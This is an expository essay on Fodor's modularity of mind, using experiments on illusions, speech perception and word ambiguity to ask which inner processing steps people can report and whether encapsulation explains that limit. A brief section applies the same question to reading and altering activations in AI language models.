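# Which Inner Steps a System Can Report: Informational Encapsulation and the Opacity of Sub-processes

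## What it means for an inner step to be available for report

A person who hears "The neighbour's dog has eaten the post" understands it almost at once, but understanding takes several steps. The brain receives a continuous pattern of sound from the ear, picks out speech sounds, groups them into words, works out the grammar (the dog did the eating, and it belongs to the neighbour) and arrives at a meaning. The hearer can easily report what the speaker said, but if asked how they divided the sound into words, or what marked "dog" as the subject, most hearers can say little beyond what they remember from school.

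For much of what minds do, people seem able to report the result far better than the steps that produced it. This happens when they recognise a face, judge a distance or find the word they want. Philosophers and psychologists have asked why these steps stay hidden and, if they do, how far to trust people's explanations of their own behaviour. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the question its best-known modern form in the 1980s, and researchers now ask it about artificial language models as well.

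An *intermediate representation* is information that a process computes and uses to get from its input to its output. Fodor's word was "interlevel". In the example, the sequence of speech sounds and the grammatical structure are intermediate representations, and the meaning is the output. The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. For example, the word "dog" is the output of word recognition but an intermediate representation in understanding the sentence.

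According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), speech comprehension probably involves a great many representations, of which only the meaning reaches consciousness. This is a little too strong for ordinary listening, since people can usually repeat the words they have just heard. In speech shadowing, where listeners repeat speech as they hear it, they typically lag by about a quarter of a second, or roughly one syllable. Listeners evidently have access to some record of the words as well as the meaning, so availability for report is better treated as a matter of degree.

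### What enters a process and what leaves it

A process can be cut off from the rest of the mind in two directions. *Informational encapsulation* limits what enters. An encapsulated process can use only its current input and its own store of information, not information held elsewhere in the system. One of Fodor's examples was the parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Fodor allowed the parser two sources, the acoustic facts that the ear supplies and an internally stored grammar of the language. Such a parser could not use the hearer's knowledge that a particular dog is placid and never touches paper.

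The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outward. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to a viewer who has measured both lines and is fully convinced that they are equal. The viewer has the correct information, but the process that produces the appearance of length does not use it. Fodor's *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) adds that wanting the illusion to go away does not help either, so the process ignores at least some desires as well as some beliefs. Fodor thought this arrangement sensible because animals whose prejudices and wishes affect what they see tend to get killed.

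Fodor compared perception with a reflex. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. A chess move, by contrast, depends on what the player believes about the board and the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win. Perception is like choosing a chess move in that it involves inference, because the light that reaches the eye is compatible with many scenes and the visual system has to supply the missing information. But this inference uses only a restricted set of premises, so, like the blink, it can be unaffected by what the person believes.

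Earlier psychologists had noticed that illusions persist but had not drawn this conclusion. Jerome Bruner, whose "New Look" movement treated perception as continuous with thought, mentioned the Müller-Lyer lines but thought it more important that perception and thinking both involve inference. Fodor replied that an inference needs some background information, but this doesn't mean it can draw on everything the perceiver knows.

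Fodor concluded from the illusion only that perception does not have access to everything the perceiver knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research from 1966 in which Western adults were more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune. Years of visual experience, perhaps in childhood, may therefore shape the perceptual process. This is compatible with encapsulation in Fodor's sense, which concerns whether a belief just acquired by measuring the lines with a ruler can change how they look.

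*Cognitive impenetrability* is narrower than encapsulation and requires only that beliefs and desires do not directly influence the process. Encapsulated processes all meet this condition, but some processes that meet it are not encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a film of a mouth saying "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear "da". The processing of speech sounds may therefore draw on vision, and so not be fully encapsulated from the other senses, even if the hearer's beliefs cannot change the result.

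*Inaccessibility* limits what leaves a process, rather than what enters it. The process's intermediate representations are not available to the rest of the system or for report. A jury in a criminal trial works under both limits. Jurors may consider only the evidence that the court admits, and they deliberate in private and announce a verdict without reasons. A judge who sits alone may follow the same rules of evidence yet publish a judgment that sets out every step. One limit can therefore exist without the other in principle, although philosophers often treat them as two aspects of the same thing. Whether one explains the other in human minds is disputed.

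### Modules and central cognition

Fodor used the word *module* for a specialised process with most of a list of nine features, the most important being encapsulation. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) declined to define the term strictly and held that modularity comes in degrees, so that a system is modular "to some interesting extent". The 1985 summary gives a more workable description, comparing a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database. The module can use that database and present stimulation, but at least some of the information elsewhere in the mind is unavailable to it. This restriction comes from the mind's structure and is fairly rigid and permanent, so merely forgetting to consider a relevant fact does not count as encapsulation.

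Encapsulation also differs from specialisation. Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* that specialisation restricts the inputs a process can handle, whereas encapsulation restricts the information it can use once it has started. For example, a process would be specialised and unencapsulated if it responded only to faces but could use everything its owner knew about who was likely to be in the room.

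Fodor contrasted modules with *central cognition*, the general-purpose processes that form beliefs, plan and decide. Central cognition combines the outputs of modules with everything else the person knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes two features that Fodor thought distinctive of central cognition. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other, and the support for a hypothesis depends on the belief system as a whole, as when someone settles on the simplest overall account. A person deciding whether the dog really did eat the post may consider the neighbour's honesty, when the postman calls and the state of the doormat, because the mind's architecture doesn't exclude any of this information.

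Deliberate report draws on central cognition, so on Fodor's picture, what a hearer can say about a sentence depends on what the language module passes on. He argued that only the module's final output is freely accessible. According to Samuels, evolutionary psychologists tend to use the word "module" for any system with its own evolved function, whether or not it is encapsulated, and many of them think such systems make up most or even all of the mind. Calling a system a module in this looser sense implies nothing about what a person can report.

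### Decodable, usable, reportable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system as inaccessible if its intermediate representations do not reach consciousness and so cannot appear in an explicit report. Samuels describes inaccessibility as a limit on other mental systems' access to a module's computations. These conditions differ because information might reach other systems and guide what a person does without reaching speech. A scientist who measures the system from outside has another kind of access.

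It helps to separate three questions about any inner step. The first is whether an outside observer can recover the information from the system's internal activity, in which case the information is *decodable*. The second is whether the rest of the system can use it, for instance in learning or in choosing what to do. The third is whether the system can report it.

If a system can report a piece of information, the processes that produce its speech must be able to use that information. If they can use it, it must be present somewhere in the system's activity, where a good enough instrument could in principle detect it. Neither inference works in reverse. A botanist can identify dry summers from a tree's rings, but the tree does not use this information. Similarly, brain activity may contain information that an experimenter can read but that no later process in the brain uses.

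A system can also use an inner step without reporting it, as an experiment from 1969 suggests. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it. Some volunteers were given a good reason, that the research was very important and nothing could be learned without more shocks. Others were given a poor one, essentially that the experimenter was curious. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) recount in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that the volunteers with the poor reason learned better in the second round and showed a weaker electrical response in the skin, a common measure of arousal. The proposed explanation was that these volunteers, having no good reason to accept the shocks, had come to evaluate them as less painful. Yet they did not report the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did.

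If that explanation is right, the lowered evaluation is an inner step for which the three answers differ. An observer could detect it crudely through the skin, and it affected how well people learned, but it did not show up in what they said. This inference is open to doubt, because a difference that fails to reach statistical significance may still exist, and verbal ratings of pain could be less sensitive than a skin measurement. But Nisbett and Wilson found no significant verbal difference in most of the comparable studies they collected, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one rating scale.

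A correct statement about an inner step does not prove that the speaker has access to that step. A linguist who hears the sentence about the dog may correctly say, "I have just assigned 'dog' the role of subject." But the linguist knows this from linguistics and would say the same of any other English speaker who heard the sentence. A step is available for report, in the sense used here, only if the step itself helps produce the statement. Otherwise the speaker is applying a theory, even if the theory is true.

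### Products and processes before Fodor

The idea that perception involves hidden inference long predates Fodor. In the nineteenth century the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perceivers reach conclusions about the objects around them by *unconscious inference*, which resembles reasoning from evidence but is not done knowingly. According to *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, he regarded these inferences as psychological and physiological operations that scientists could study empirically. In the 1950s the American psychologist Karl Lashley went further, claiming that no activity of mind is ever conscious. For example, a person with the knack can think a thought in dactylic hexameter, the metre of Homer, and have no idea how the words came to fit. George Miller wrote in 1962 that what appears spontaneously in consciousness is "the result of thinking,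 not the process of thinking". His example was that people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it came to them. Ulric Neisser made the same distinction in 1967 between the constructive processes of perception, which never appear in consciousness, and their products, which do. He thought this description seemed to fit the higher mental processes too.

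Nisbett and Wilson were sympathetic to that last extension, but pointed out that none of these psychologists cited data on higher processes such as judgment and choice. Their confidence came from research on perception and memory. People usually can't say how they perceived or remembered something, but they answer fluently when asked why they like someone or why they took a job. If the processes behind liking and choosing are as hidden as those behind hearing a sentence, these fluent answers must come from something other than observing the process, and a theory of report has to explain what that is.

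### Reading and changing the inner steps of a language model

Progress on such questions in people is slow, partly because experimenters can seldom record a single inner step in a living brain, let alone alter one. They can do both in artificial language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes an answer one small piece at a time. Each piece passes through many processing stages, called layers, and the list of numbers that represents the piece at a given layer is an *activation*. An experimenter can copy any activation exactly and train a second, simpler program to recover information from it, such as whether the sentence is about a dog. The experimenter can also change the numbers while the model is running, for example by adding the pattern that usually accompanies text about dogs, and then see what the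 model does differently.

An experimenter can read an activation to see whether the information is decodable, then change it to test whether later stages use that information. If they do, the model's behaviour should change in a predictable way. The experimenter can also ask the model about the altered step and compare its answer with the change, whose content and timing are known. Zimbardo and colleagues had no such check, because they had to infer the volunteers' lowered evaluation of the shocks from the same behaviour it was supposed to explain.

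## Fodor's case that only the final output is freely accessible

In 1983 Fodor could not directly observe a listener's intermediate representations. *The Modularity of Mind* therefore bases its case for inaccessibility on what people fail to report about things they have just seen or heard, and on how quickly they respond to them. Most of this case is in section III.3, which covers the feature of modules that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls limited central accessibility.

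Fodor had already argued that perception is mandatory: people who hear a sentence in their own language cannot choose to hear it as mere noise. In Section III.3, he added that, to a first approximation, they can hear it only as a sentence. Listeners process speech through a series of representations, each further removed from the signal at the ear than the one before. Fodor claimed that the later a representation comes in this series, the more easily central cognition can access it. He counted a representation as accessible if the person could report it explicitly.

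Fodor claims that central cognition has full and free access to the final output, but can reach some of the earlier levels only "at a price" in attention or memory. The lowest levels, those closest to the signals from the sense organs, he says are "absolutely inaccessible". Several of his examples support the claim that reaching earlier levels takes attention or memory, but not the claim that the lowest levels are absolutely inaccessible.

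### Watches, pennies and the wording of sentences

Someone who has just looked at their watch and told you the time may well be unable to describe the numerals on the dial without looking again. Fodor took this as a sign that the visual system had registered the details of the dial but made only the time readily available.

The example is weaker than it looks, because reading a watch may not require processing the shapes of the numerals. Many watches have no numerals, and people read them from the angle of the hands. If the visual system did not determine whether the numerals were Roman or Arabic on that occasion, there was no intermediate representation of this to which the viewer lacked access.

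The same doubt applies to a better-known example. Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams (1979), in *Long-term memory for a common object*, asked American adults, who had handled pennies for years, to draw both sides of one from memory. Of eight main features, such as Lincoln's head and the date, the typical participant remembered and correctly placed only three. In another experiment, fewer than half of the participants could pick out the correct drawing from a set of fifteen.

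But anyone looking at a penny can say which way Lincoln is facing. They have access to the feature then, but lack a lasting record of it. A later experiment makes it likely that they never formed a good one. In *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, participants studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute and afterwards recalled it better than the penny. Years of using pennies had left them with a poorer memory, presumably because telling a penny from other coins takes little more than its colour and size. The coin experiments are therefore evidence about what people bother to store.

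Fodor's third example comes closer to a true intermediate representation, since nobody can understand a sentence without registering its words and their order. In *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, Jacqueline Sachs (1967) played people recorded passages and then tested them on one sentence from each. In a passage about the invention of the telescope, the sentence was "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." The test sentence was either identical, changed only in form ("He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it"), or changed in meaning, with Galileo as the sender. When tested immediately, listeners noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, a little under half a minute, they still noticed most changes of meaning but did little better than guess about changes of form.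 Fodor makes the same point with a joke, asking readers which of two nearly identical phrasings they have just read.

Fodor proposed that the language system discards its earlier representations once the later stages have used them. People can keep the wording if they try, for instance when they expect a test, but this takes memory and attention that they would otherwise use for the content. This is what access "at a price" means. The proposal explains Sachs's results well, but it requires Fodor to concede that the listeners had the wording to begin with.

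### Forgetting and lack of access

Experiments on letters led Fodor to make this concession openly. In *Chronometric analysis of classification* (1967), Michael Posner and Ronald Mitchell showed people two letters and asked them to judge as quickly as possible whether both had the same name. The correct answer was "same" for "A" and "a" as well as for "A" and "A". People answered faster, by less than a tenth of a second, when the letters had the same shape. Evidently they could judge from the shapes alone, without waiting for the names. In later experiments, Posner and colleagues put a delay between the two letters. The advantage of identical shapes shrank as the delay grew, and had nearly gone after about two seconds.

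In Fodor's scheme, a letter's shape is a lower level of representation than its name. Yet the shape can guide a deliberate response if the response comes soon enough. So when people cannot report such a detail a few seconds later, the information may have reached central cognition and then been lost. Fodor accepted that this explains some of the failures.

An *unrecalled* representation was once available to central cognition but no longer is, while an *inaccessible* one never was. One way to tell them apart is to question people sooner. If they can report the detail immediately, as Sachs's listeners could, a later failure to report it is a failure of memory. If they cannot report it even immediately, and even when they know what to listen for, inaccessibility is the better explanation. But any report takes time to prepare, so a representation that lasts only a fraction of a second may be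 gone before the person can begin to describe it, which makes the two possibilities very hard to separate.

To support his claim of absolute inaccessibility, Fodor needed a case in which information affects behaviour immediately but people cannot report it even at that moment. The most promising candidate came from speech.

### An acoustic difference within one speech sound

In English, "ba" and "pa" differ mainly in *voice onset time*, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. This delay is near zero for a typical "b" and around 40 milliseconds or more for a typical "p", but it varies from one utterance to the next. Alvin Liberman and colleagues reported in 1957 that listeners seemed not to hear much of this kind of variation. Listeners could easily tell apart two sounds that counted as different consonants, but did little better than chance with an equally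 large acoustic difference between two versions of the same consonant. Psychologists called this *categorical perception* and concluded that listeners hear the category and lose the acoustic detail.

Pisoni and Tash (1974), in *Reaction times to comparisons within and across phonetic categories*, used Posner's method to look for the missing detail. They synthesised seven syllables whose voice onset time rose from 0 to 60 milliseconds in steps of 10. Nine listeners first labelled each syllable as "ba" or "pa". The labels split the series cleanly at about 30 milliseconds. The listeners then heard the syllables in pairs, a quarter of a second apart, and pressed one key if both were the same speech sound and another if they were not.

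In some of the pairs that called for the answer "same", the syllables were physically identical. In the others they differed by 20 milliseconds of voice onset time but lay on the same side of the boundary. Listeners answered 41 milliseconds faster on average when the syllables were identical, though both kinds of pair should have taken equally long if listeners had retained only the category. For "ba" the mean times were 359 milliseconds for identical pairs and 390 for the others, and for "pa" they were 284 and 333. Listeners also took longer to answer "different" when the two syllables were only 20 milliseconds apart across the boundary than when they were 40 or 60 apart.

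Pisoni and Tash explained these times by proposing that listeners make up to two comparisons. Listeners first compare the sounds acoustically and can answer at once if they match exactly or differ greatly. If the acoustic similarity is middling, they have to work out each sound's category and compare the categories, which takes longer. Pisoni and Tash also considered whether the effect was an artefact of one "ba" syllable, which lay fairly close to the boundary and which listeners had labelled less consistently than the others. If that syllable had produced the whole effect, the "pa" pairs should have shown no difference, but their difference was larger than that of the "ba" pairs.

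Fodor took this to be an acoustic difference that people cannot hear but that still slows their judgement. Listeners seem unlikely to have forgotten the difference, since the whole trial takes about a second. Some process that leads to the key press has access to the acoustic information, but on this reading the listener has access only to the consonant.

Pisoni and Tash instead concluded from their results that "acoustic information for stop consonants is available to listeners", depending on the task. The design of their experiment gives this some support. Listeners had to judge whether two syllables were the same speech sound, not whether they sounded exactly alike. They answered "same" for 99% of the pairs that differed within a category, but this was the correct answer even for someone who clearly heard the difference. The reaction times show that listeners could use the acoustic information,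 but the experiment did not test whether they could report it. The belief that they couldn't came from earlier work on categorical perception.

That earlier work has not held up well. Researchers usually played three sounds, about a second apart, and asked listeners whether the third matched the first or the second. Listeners had to remember two sounds while judging the third, and memory for the category lasts longer than memory for fine acoustic detail. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2003 study in which Schouten and colleagues compared several tasks using the same stimuli. People discriminated sounds within a category better when the task relied less on memory. In the task that relied on it least, they discriminated the sounds well, and the category boundary did not affect their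 performance. Longer gaps between sounds made performance more categorical, much as longer gaps had removed the advantage of identical shapes in Posner's experiments.

Practice also helps listeners hear differences between sounds in the same category. *Noncategorical perception of stop consonants differing in VOT* (Carney, Widin and Viemeister, 1977) reports that listeners showed "excellent within-category discrimination" in three tasks after moderate training, in which they compared sounds with a fixed standard and learned after each trial whether they had been right. *The myth of categorical perception* (McMurray, 2022) reviews fifty years of research on categorical perception and concludes that the phenomenon is an artefact of the tasks psychologists used, and that listeners keep fine acoustic detail because it lets them process speech more flexibly.

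So Fodor's best example of an absolutely inaccessible level looks more like one that listeners can access with some training, or when the task demands less of their memory. Ordinary listeners can even give graded reports if the experimenter lets them. *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* describes a method in which people hear a sound somewhere between "s" and "sh" and click on a line to show where it falls. Their ratings follow the acoustics, although some people use the whole line and others click mostly near the ends.

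These listeners may not have had access to the intermediate level itself, though. Someone who rates a sound as "mostly s" is reporting how good an example of "s" it seems, and this could be a property of the output. The speech system might output a consonant with a degree of confidence attached, but not the measurement behind it. An eye-tracking experiment in *Moving away from deficiency models* fits this picture. People heard words on a scale from "beach" to "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. Even when they correctly chose the beach, they looked at the peach more often when the voice onset time was 10 milliseconds than when it was zero. The competing word was evidently slightly active, so the acoustic detail had affected later stages of processing as well as the early ones. No listener in these studies had to report a voice onset time, and people who haven't studied phonetics are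 unlikely to know that it exists.

The way people locate sounds may be a better case for absolute inaccessibility. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, by at most about two thirds of a millisecond, and the auditory system works out the direction from this difference. In a commentary on Fodor's book, Mattingly and Liberman (1985) note that people hear a single sound in a place, rather than two unsynchronised sounds, one at each ear. The listener has access to the computed direction but not to the time difference used to compute it.

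### Two meanings of one word

A second line of research concerns words with more than one meaning. Listeners usually notice only the meaning that fits. In *Lexical access during sentence comprehension*, David Swinney (1979) asked what happens to the other meanings. Fodor discussed the experiment mainly in connection with encapsulation, but it is also relevant to access.

Participants listened to short passages through headphones. In one, a man was not surprised to find "spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in a room in a government building. Just as the word "bugs" ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the participant had to decide as quickly as possible whether it was a real word. The string might be "ant", which relates to the insect meaning of "bugs", "spy", which relates to the hidden-microphone meaning, or an unrelated word such as "sew". People recognise a word faster if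 they have just been thinking of something related to it, an effect called *priming*. A faster response to "spy" than to "sew" would therefore suggest that the listener's language system had retrieved the hidden-microphone meaning, even though the sentence was plainly about insects.

Swinney found faster responses to both "ant" and "spy". When the letters appeared four syllables later, only responses to "ant" were faster. The system seems to have briefly retrieved both meanings of "bugs" and then dropped the one that did not fit, without the listener noticing that there had been a choice.

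One objection to this interpretation is that the averages could show priming for both meanings even if hardly anyone had retrieved both. Thomas Hogaboam and Charles Perfetti had proposed in 1975 that people look up one meaning at a time, starting with the most common, and stop when they find one that fits. On their account, if a word's two meanings are about equally common, some people will start with one and some with the other.

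Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, tested this with words that had one very common meaning and one rare one. In a preliminary survey, 89% of people on average gave the common meaning first. The critical sentences had contexts that favoured the common meaning, so a listener who tried the most common meaning first would stop there. Yet words related to the rare meaning still had an advantage when they appeared immediately after the ambiguous word. When they appeared a second and a half later, the advantage was gone and only the relevant meaning remained active.

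Other researchers have since found that context can take effect earlier. *Context Can Constrain Lexical Access* (1986) reports experiments in which only the appropriate meaning became active. *Words in context*, a review of research on the brain's electrical responses, concludes that retrieving a word and fitting it into its context are partly interdependent. According to *Processing Homophones Interactively*, a study of eye movements, decades of research have produced no definitive answer. Where context does exclude the unwanted meaning from the start, the listener has no second meaning to be unaware of. Swinney's conclusion is safer for sentences whose context leaves both meanings open. Onifer and Swinney considered the evidence for these sentences reasonably strong, although they also listed several experiments that had failed to find a second meaning.

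But even if both meanings become active, it doesn't follow that the second one is inaccessible. Onifer and Swinney state that only the final result of a perceptual process can generally reach awareness, but their task measured how fast people recognised words on a screen. They designed it so that listeners would not pay attention to the ambiguity, which makes it a poor test of what listeners could report if they tried. People do sometimes notice a second meaning, as when they understand a pun.

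In reply to this sort of evidence, Onifer and Swinney suggested that a person who spots a pun might at first be aware of only one meaning, then go back to the sound of the word and look up another. The second meaning would then become reportable through a new search, while the original, momentary activation stayed hidden. This is possible, and it would explain Hogaboam and Perfetti's finding that people have more trouble noticing that a word is ambiguous when the context calls for its most common meaning. It is also difficult to test, because the unwanted meaning of "bugs" was gone within four syllables, or roughly a second, which leaves little time to ask about it. These experiments cannot show whether the listener never had access to that meaning or had access and lost it at once.

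### Why a mind might hide its intermediate steps

Fodor also argued that limited access would be useful, which gives some reason to expect it apart from the experiments. He starts from *perceptual constancy*, the tendency of things to look much the same while the signals reaching the sense organs change. When a friend walks towards you from the far end of a street, their image on your retina grows many times larger, but they don't seem to grow. White paper in shadow still looks white, even though it may send less light to the eye than grey paper in the sun.

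In Fodor's view, perception has these constancies because the world is much more stable than the signals it produces at the eye and ear. The visual system corrects for distance and lighting, and the result is a better guide to what is out there than the raw signal. If the processes that control planning and action could also freely use the uncorrected signal, they might rely on the size of the image instead of the size of the friend, and the correction would be wasted. The simplest way to prevent this is to give central cognition the information only after the perceptual system has finished with it. Fodor also appealed to economy, since central cognition can attend to only so much at once and the more abstract representations contain most of what a person is likely to want to know.

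The argument from constancy makes it plausible that people should rely on the corrected version by default, but it doesn't show that they need to be cut off from the uncorrected one. If consulting the earlier level took effort, people would seldom do it by accident but could still do it on the rare occasions when it helps. The argument therefore supports effortful access at least as well as complete inaccessibility. It also applies only to levels that contain something misleading. The grammatical structure of a sentence is not a distorted version of its meaning, so Fodor can appeal only to economy to explain why grammar should be hard to report.

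Painters who draw a street realistically make the distant figures small, as they are in the image before the visual system corrects it, but they do not seem to have access to that image. In *Do artists see their retinas?*, Florian Perdreau and Patrick Cavanagh (2011) asked artists and non-artists to match the size of a shape seen against a perspective grid, and the brightness of a patch seen in a cast shadow, while ignoring the surroundings. The surroundings misled the artists as much as the non-artists, even though the artists took longer over their judgements and so were probably trying hard. Perdreau and Cavanagh suggest that painters get the proportions right by comparing the picture with the scene and adjusting the picture until the two look alike. On this account, a painter can accurately copy the uncorrected image without having access to it, which favours Fodor.

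Phoneticians are a harder case. English speakers normally don't notice that the "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" does not. Students of phonetics learn to hear the difference and can then transcribe it in the speech of strangers. Like the trained listeners of Carney and colleagues, they can respond to a detail that most people overlook. Training may have given them access to an existing level of representation, or it may have taught their auditory system a new classification with its own output, while the representation used to recognise "pin" remains hidden. Skill at transcription is compatible with both explanations. To decide between them, one would need to show that what the phonetician reports is the same representation that the language system uses to identify the word.

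### What counts as the output

The second interpretation of the phoneticians risks making it true by definition that people have free access only to outputs. If a defender of Fodor can always describe a newly reportable detail as a new output, no experiment could count against the claim. A defender could treat the graded reports of speech sounds the same way. To avoid this circularity, Fodor needs a way to identify a system's output without relying on what people can report.

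One could identify the output in at least two ways. One could use timing, and treat the last representation the system computes before general reasoning takes over as the output. Or one could use encapsulation, and place the output at the point where the person's beliefs begin to affect the processing. An experimenter could in principle apply either criterion without asking for reports, though finding the exact point would be difficult in practice.

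Later in the book, Fodor made an independent proposal for language. The language system delivers the linguistic form of an utterance, and perhaps its logical form, and central cognition works out what the speaker meant. This removes the circularity but creates a problem for the example of sentence memory. If words and grammar belong to the output, listeners should have the freest access to them, yet Sachs's listeners lost them first. They kept the gist, which central cognition partly produces. Fodor could reply that the listeners did have access to the wording and then forgot it. That is probably correct, but then the example no longer concerns an intermediate level.

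The claim that access runs from the top down is easier to test, because researchers can compare levels without deciding which one is the output. Harris Savin and Thomas Bever (1970), in *The nonperceptual reality of the phoneme*, had people listen to a series of nonsense syllables and press a key when they heard a target. People responded faster when the target was a whole syllable than when it was a single sound within that syllable. Fodor's rule would predict this if the language system identifies sounds first and then assembles them into syllables. But David McNeill and Karen Lindig (1973) found that people were fastest when the target was the same kind of unit as the items in the list, so larger units did not always have the advantage. This suggests that people can direct their attention to one level or another, and that they take longer to attend to a level other than the one the task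 has led them to expect.

In *Too little and too latent*, another commentary on the book, Morton (1985) objects to Fodor's statement that in central cognition "every process has more or less uninhibited access to all the available data". Morton generally approves of Fodor's treatment of perception but points out that people have selective memories and hold contradictory beliefs. There is no reason to think they consult everything relevant when they make up their minds.

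Morton's evidence was an experiment by Debra Bekerian and John Bowers (1983) on eyewitness memory. Participants saw slides of a road accident and then answered questions, one of which mentioned the wrong road sign. In earlier studies, many people who had read such a question later chose the wrong sign in a memory test. Bekerian and Bowers showed the test slides in the same order as the original ones, and the misled participants then did about as well as the others at picking the sign they had seen. Memory of the correct sign had apparently survived, and whether people could report it depended on how they were tested. The participants had seen, understood and stored the sign, so it had already passed from perceptual modules to central cognition. A failure to report can therefore arise well after perception has produced its output.

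## Whether limits on what enters a process explain limits on what leaves it

People may fail to report a step because they have forgotten it or never attended to it. Encapsulation might be another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls encapsulation and inaccessibility "two sides of the same coin". If the two limits always went together, psychologists could predict which steps people can report by finding out what information a process can use. For example, evidence that beliefs influence vision would be a reason to expect that people can access the inner steps of vision.

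The definitions alone do not link limits on what enters a process to limits on what leaves it. The encyclopedia explains why encapsulation should make a process fast and automatic. A process that uses less information has less to do, and one that is unaffected by a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. But the encyclopedia gives no comparable reason why restricting the information a process can use should also hide its intermediate steps.

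### Four combinations

If each limit entailed the other, no process could have just one of them. Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception suggest that a process can have both. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes how Julesz made random patterns of black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, viewers saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of or behind the rest, depending on the direction. The patterns contained no other information about depth, so the visual system must have measured the mismatch between the two eyes. Viewers cannot report this measurement and say only that some dots look nearer. Stich also thought it likely that no belief could produce the measurement. A viewer who hears the exact displacement from a trustworthy experimenter will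 believe it, but the belief does not enter the visual process.

Deliberate reasoning often has no limit on what enters or leaves it. Someone working out whether the dog really ate the post can draw on anything they know and can usually tell a friend what they considered.

An adding machine that prints a running total is encapsulated but accessible. It uses only the numbers typed into it and its own arithmetic, yet anyone can read the intermediate sums from the paper. A human example is harder to find. Fodor's parser may be one, since listeners can repeat the words of a sentence they have just heard. But this counts as access to an inner step only if those words are not part of the language system's output.

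The remaining combination is an unencapsulated process with inaccessible steps. Quilty-Dunn's *Attention and Encapsulation* cites a 2012 experiment on simple deduction by Reverberi and colleagues. People consciously read a premise of the form "If there's an X then there's a Y", were then shown "There's an X" subliminally, and still reached the conclusion. Their reasoning combined information from two sources, as central cognition is supposed to do, but they could not have reported one of the premises. They would have noticed that premise if it had stayed on the screen longer, so the experiment shows only that unencapsulated reasoning can use an unreportable step on a particular occasion, not that some steps are permanently hidden.

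Neither limit therefore entails the other. They might still tend to occur together in human minds, and the evidence against encapsulation can help test whether they do. If encapsulation is what hides the steps of perception, people should have better access to those steps wherever encapsulation fails.

### Outside information in hearing and vision

The philosopher Jesse Prinz has used the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes the consonant that people hear, to argue that hearing is not encapsulated. Modularists reply that speech perception may be a single module that takes in the sights and sounds of speech and is encapsulated from everything else. On either view, listeners gain no access to the steps of the process. They hear only the altered consonant and cannot pick out the sound that reached their ears.

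The *phoneme restoration effect* concerns knowledge of words. In 1970 Richard Warren recorded a sentence about state governors meeting their "legislatures" and replaced the first "s" in that word with a cough. Listeners filled in the missing sound. Modularists can reasonably reply that this apparent influence of general understanding on hearing arises within a language module, since only one English word fits the gap and such a module would naturally contain a list of English words.

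A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. Listeners heard "The *eel is on the axle" or "The *eel is on the orange", where the asterisk marks the missing sound. They filled the gap with "wh" in the first sentence and "p" in the second. "Wheel" and "peel" are both English words, so a word list cannot determine which one listeners hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to suggest that speech perception is sensitive to context after all. A modularist could reply that the word list itself links "wheel" with "axle", much as "bugs" briefly activates both "ant" and "spy". Or listeners may hear an incomplete word and then guess the rest.

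These explanations predict different reports. A listener who guessed should be able to say so, and to give "axle" as the reason. If "axle" changed what the listener heard, they would hear "wheel" without knowing that a later word had decided it. So the step is least accessible under the explanation that counts most strongly against encapsulation. If encapsulation were what hid the step, we would expect the opposite.

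In the *double-flash illusion*, people shown one flash accompanied by two beeps report seeing two flashes. A single specialised module is much less plausible here, since flashes and beeps share no obvious subject matter such as speech. The modularist's best reply is to weaken the claim. Fodor held only that perception cannot use everything a person knows, so vision could use information from hearing without using the person's beliefs.

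Eye movements provide a similar example. When the eyes jump, the image sweeps across the retina, yet the world seems to stay still. Wayne Wu, in a reply to Quilty-Dunn, explains that the system that controls the eyes sends the visual system a signal about the coming movement, which the visual system uses to correct for the shift. Wu adds that even Fodor accepted this as a failure of encapsulation. Perception here uses information from elsewhere in the mind, but people still cannot report the signal or the correction.

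### Cultural variation in the Müller-Lyer illusion

Research from 1966 on the Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that vision depends on where a person grew up. Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies and proposed that the illusion comes from living among the straight edges and right-angled corners of carpentered buildings. Modularists can accept this, because encapsulation does not rule out such slow effects of experience. Even Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich, who used the research to criticise Fodor, conceded that it does not show beliefs changing how the lines look from one moment to the next.

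Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture does not produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. In one of the experiments they review, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal in length but had the illusion's arrowheads at their ends, the guppies preferred the one that looks longer to people. The illusion also occurs in figures without straight lines, in senses other than vision, and in people born blind who later gained their sight.

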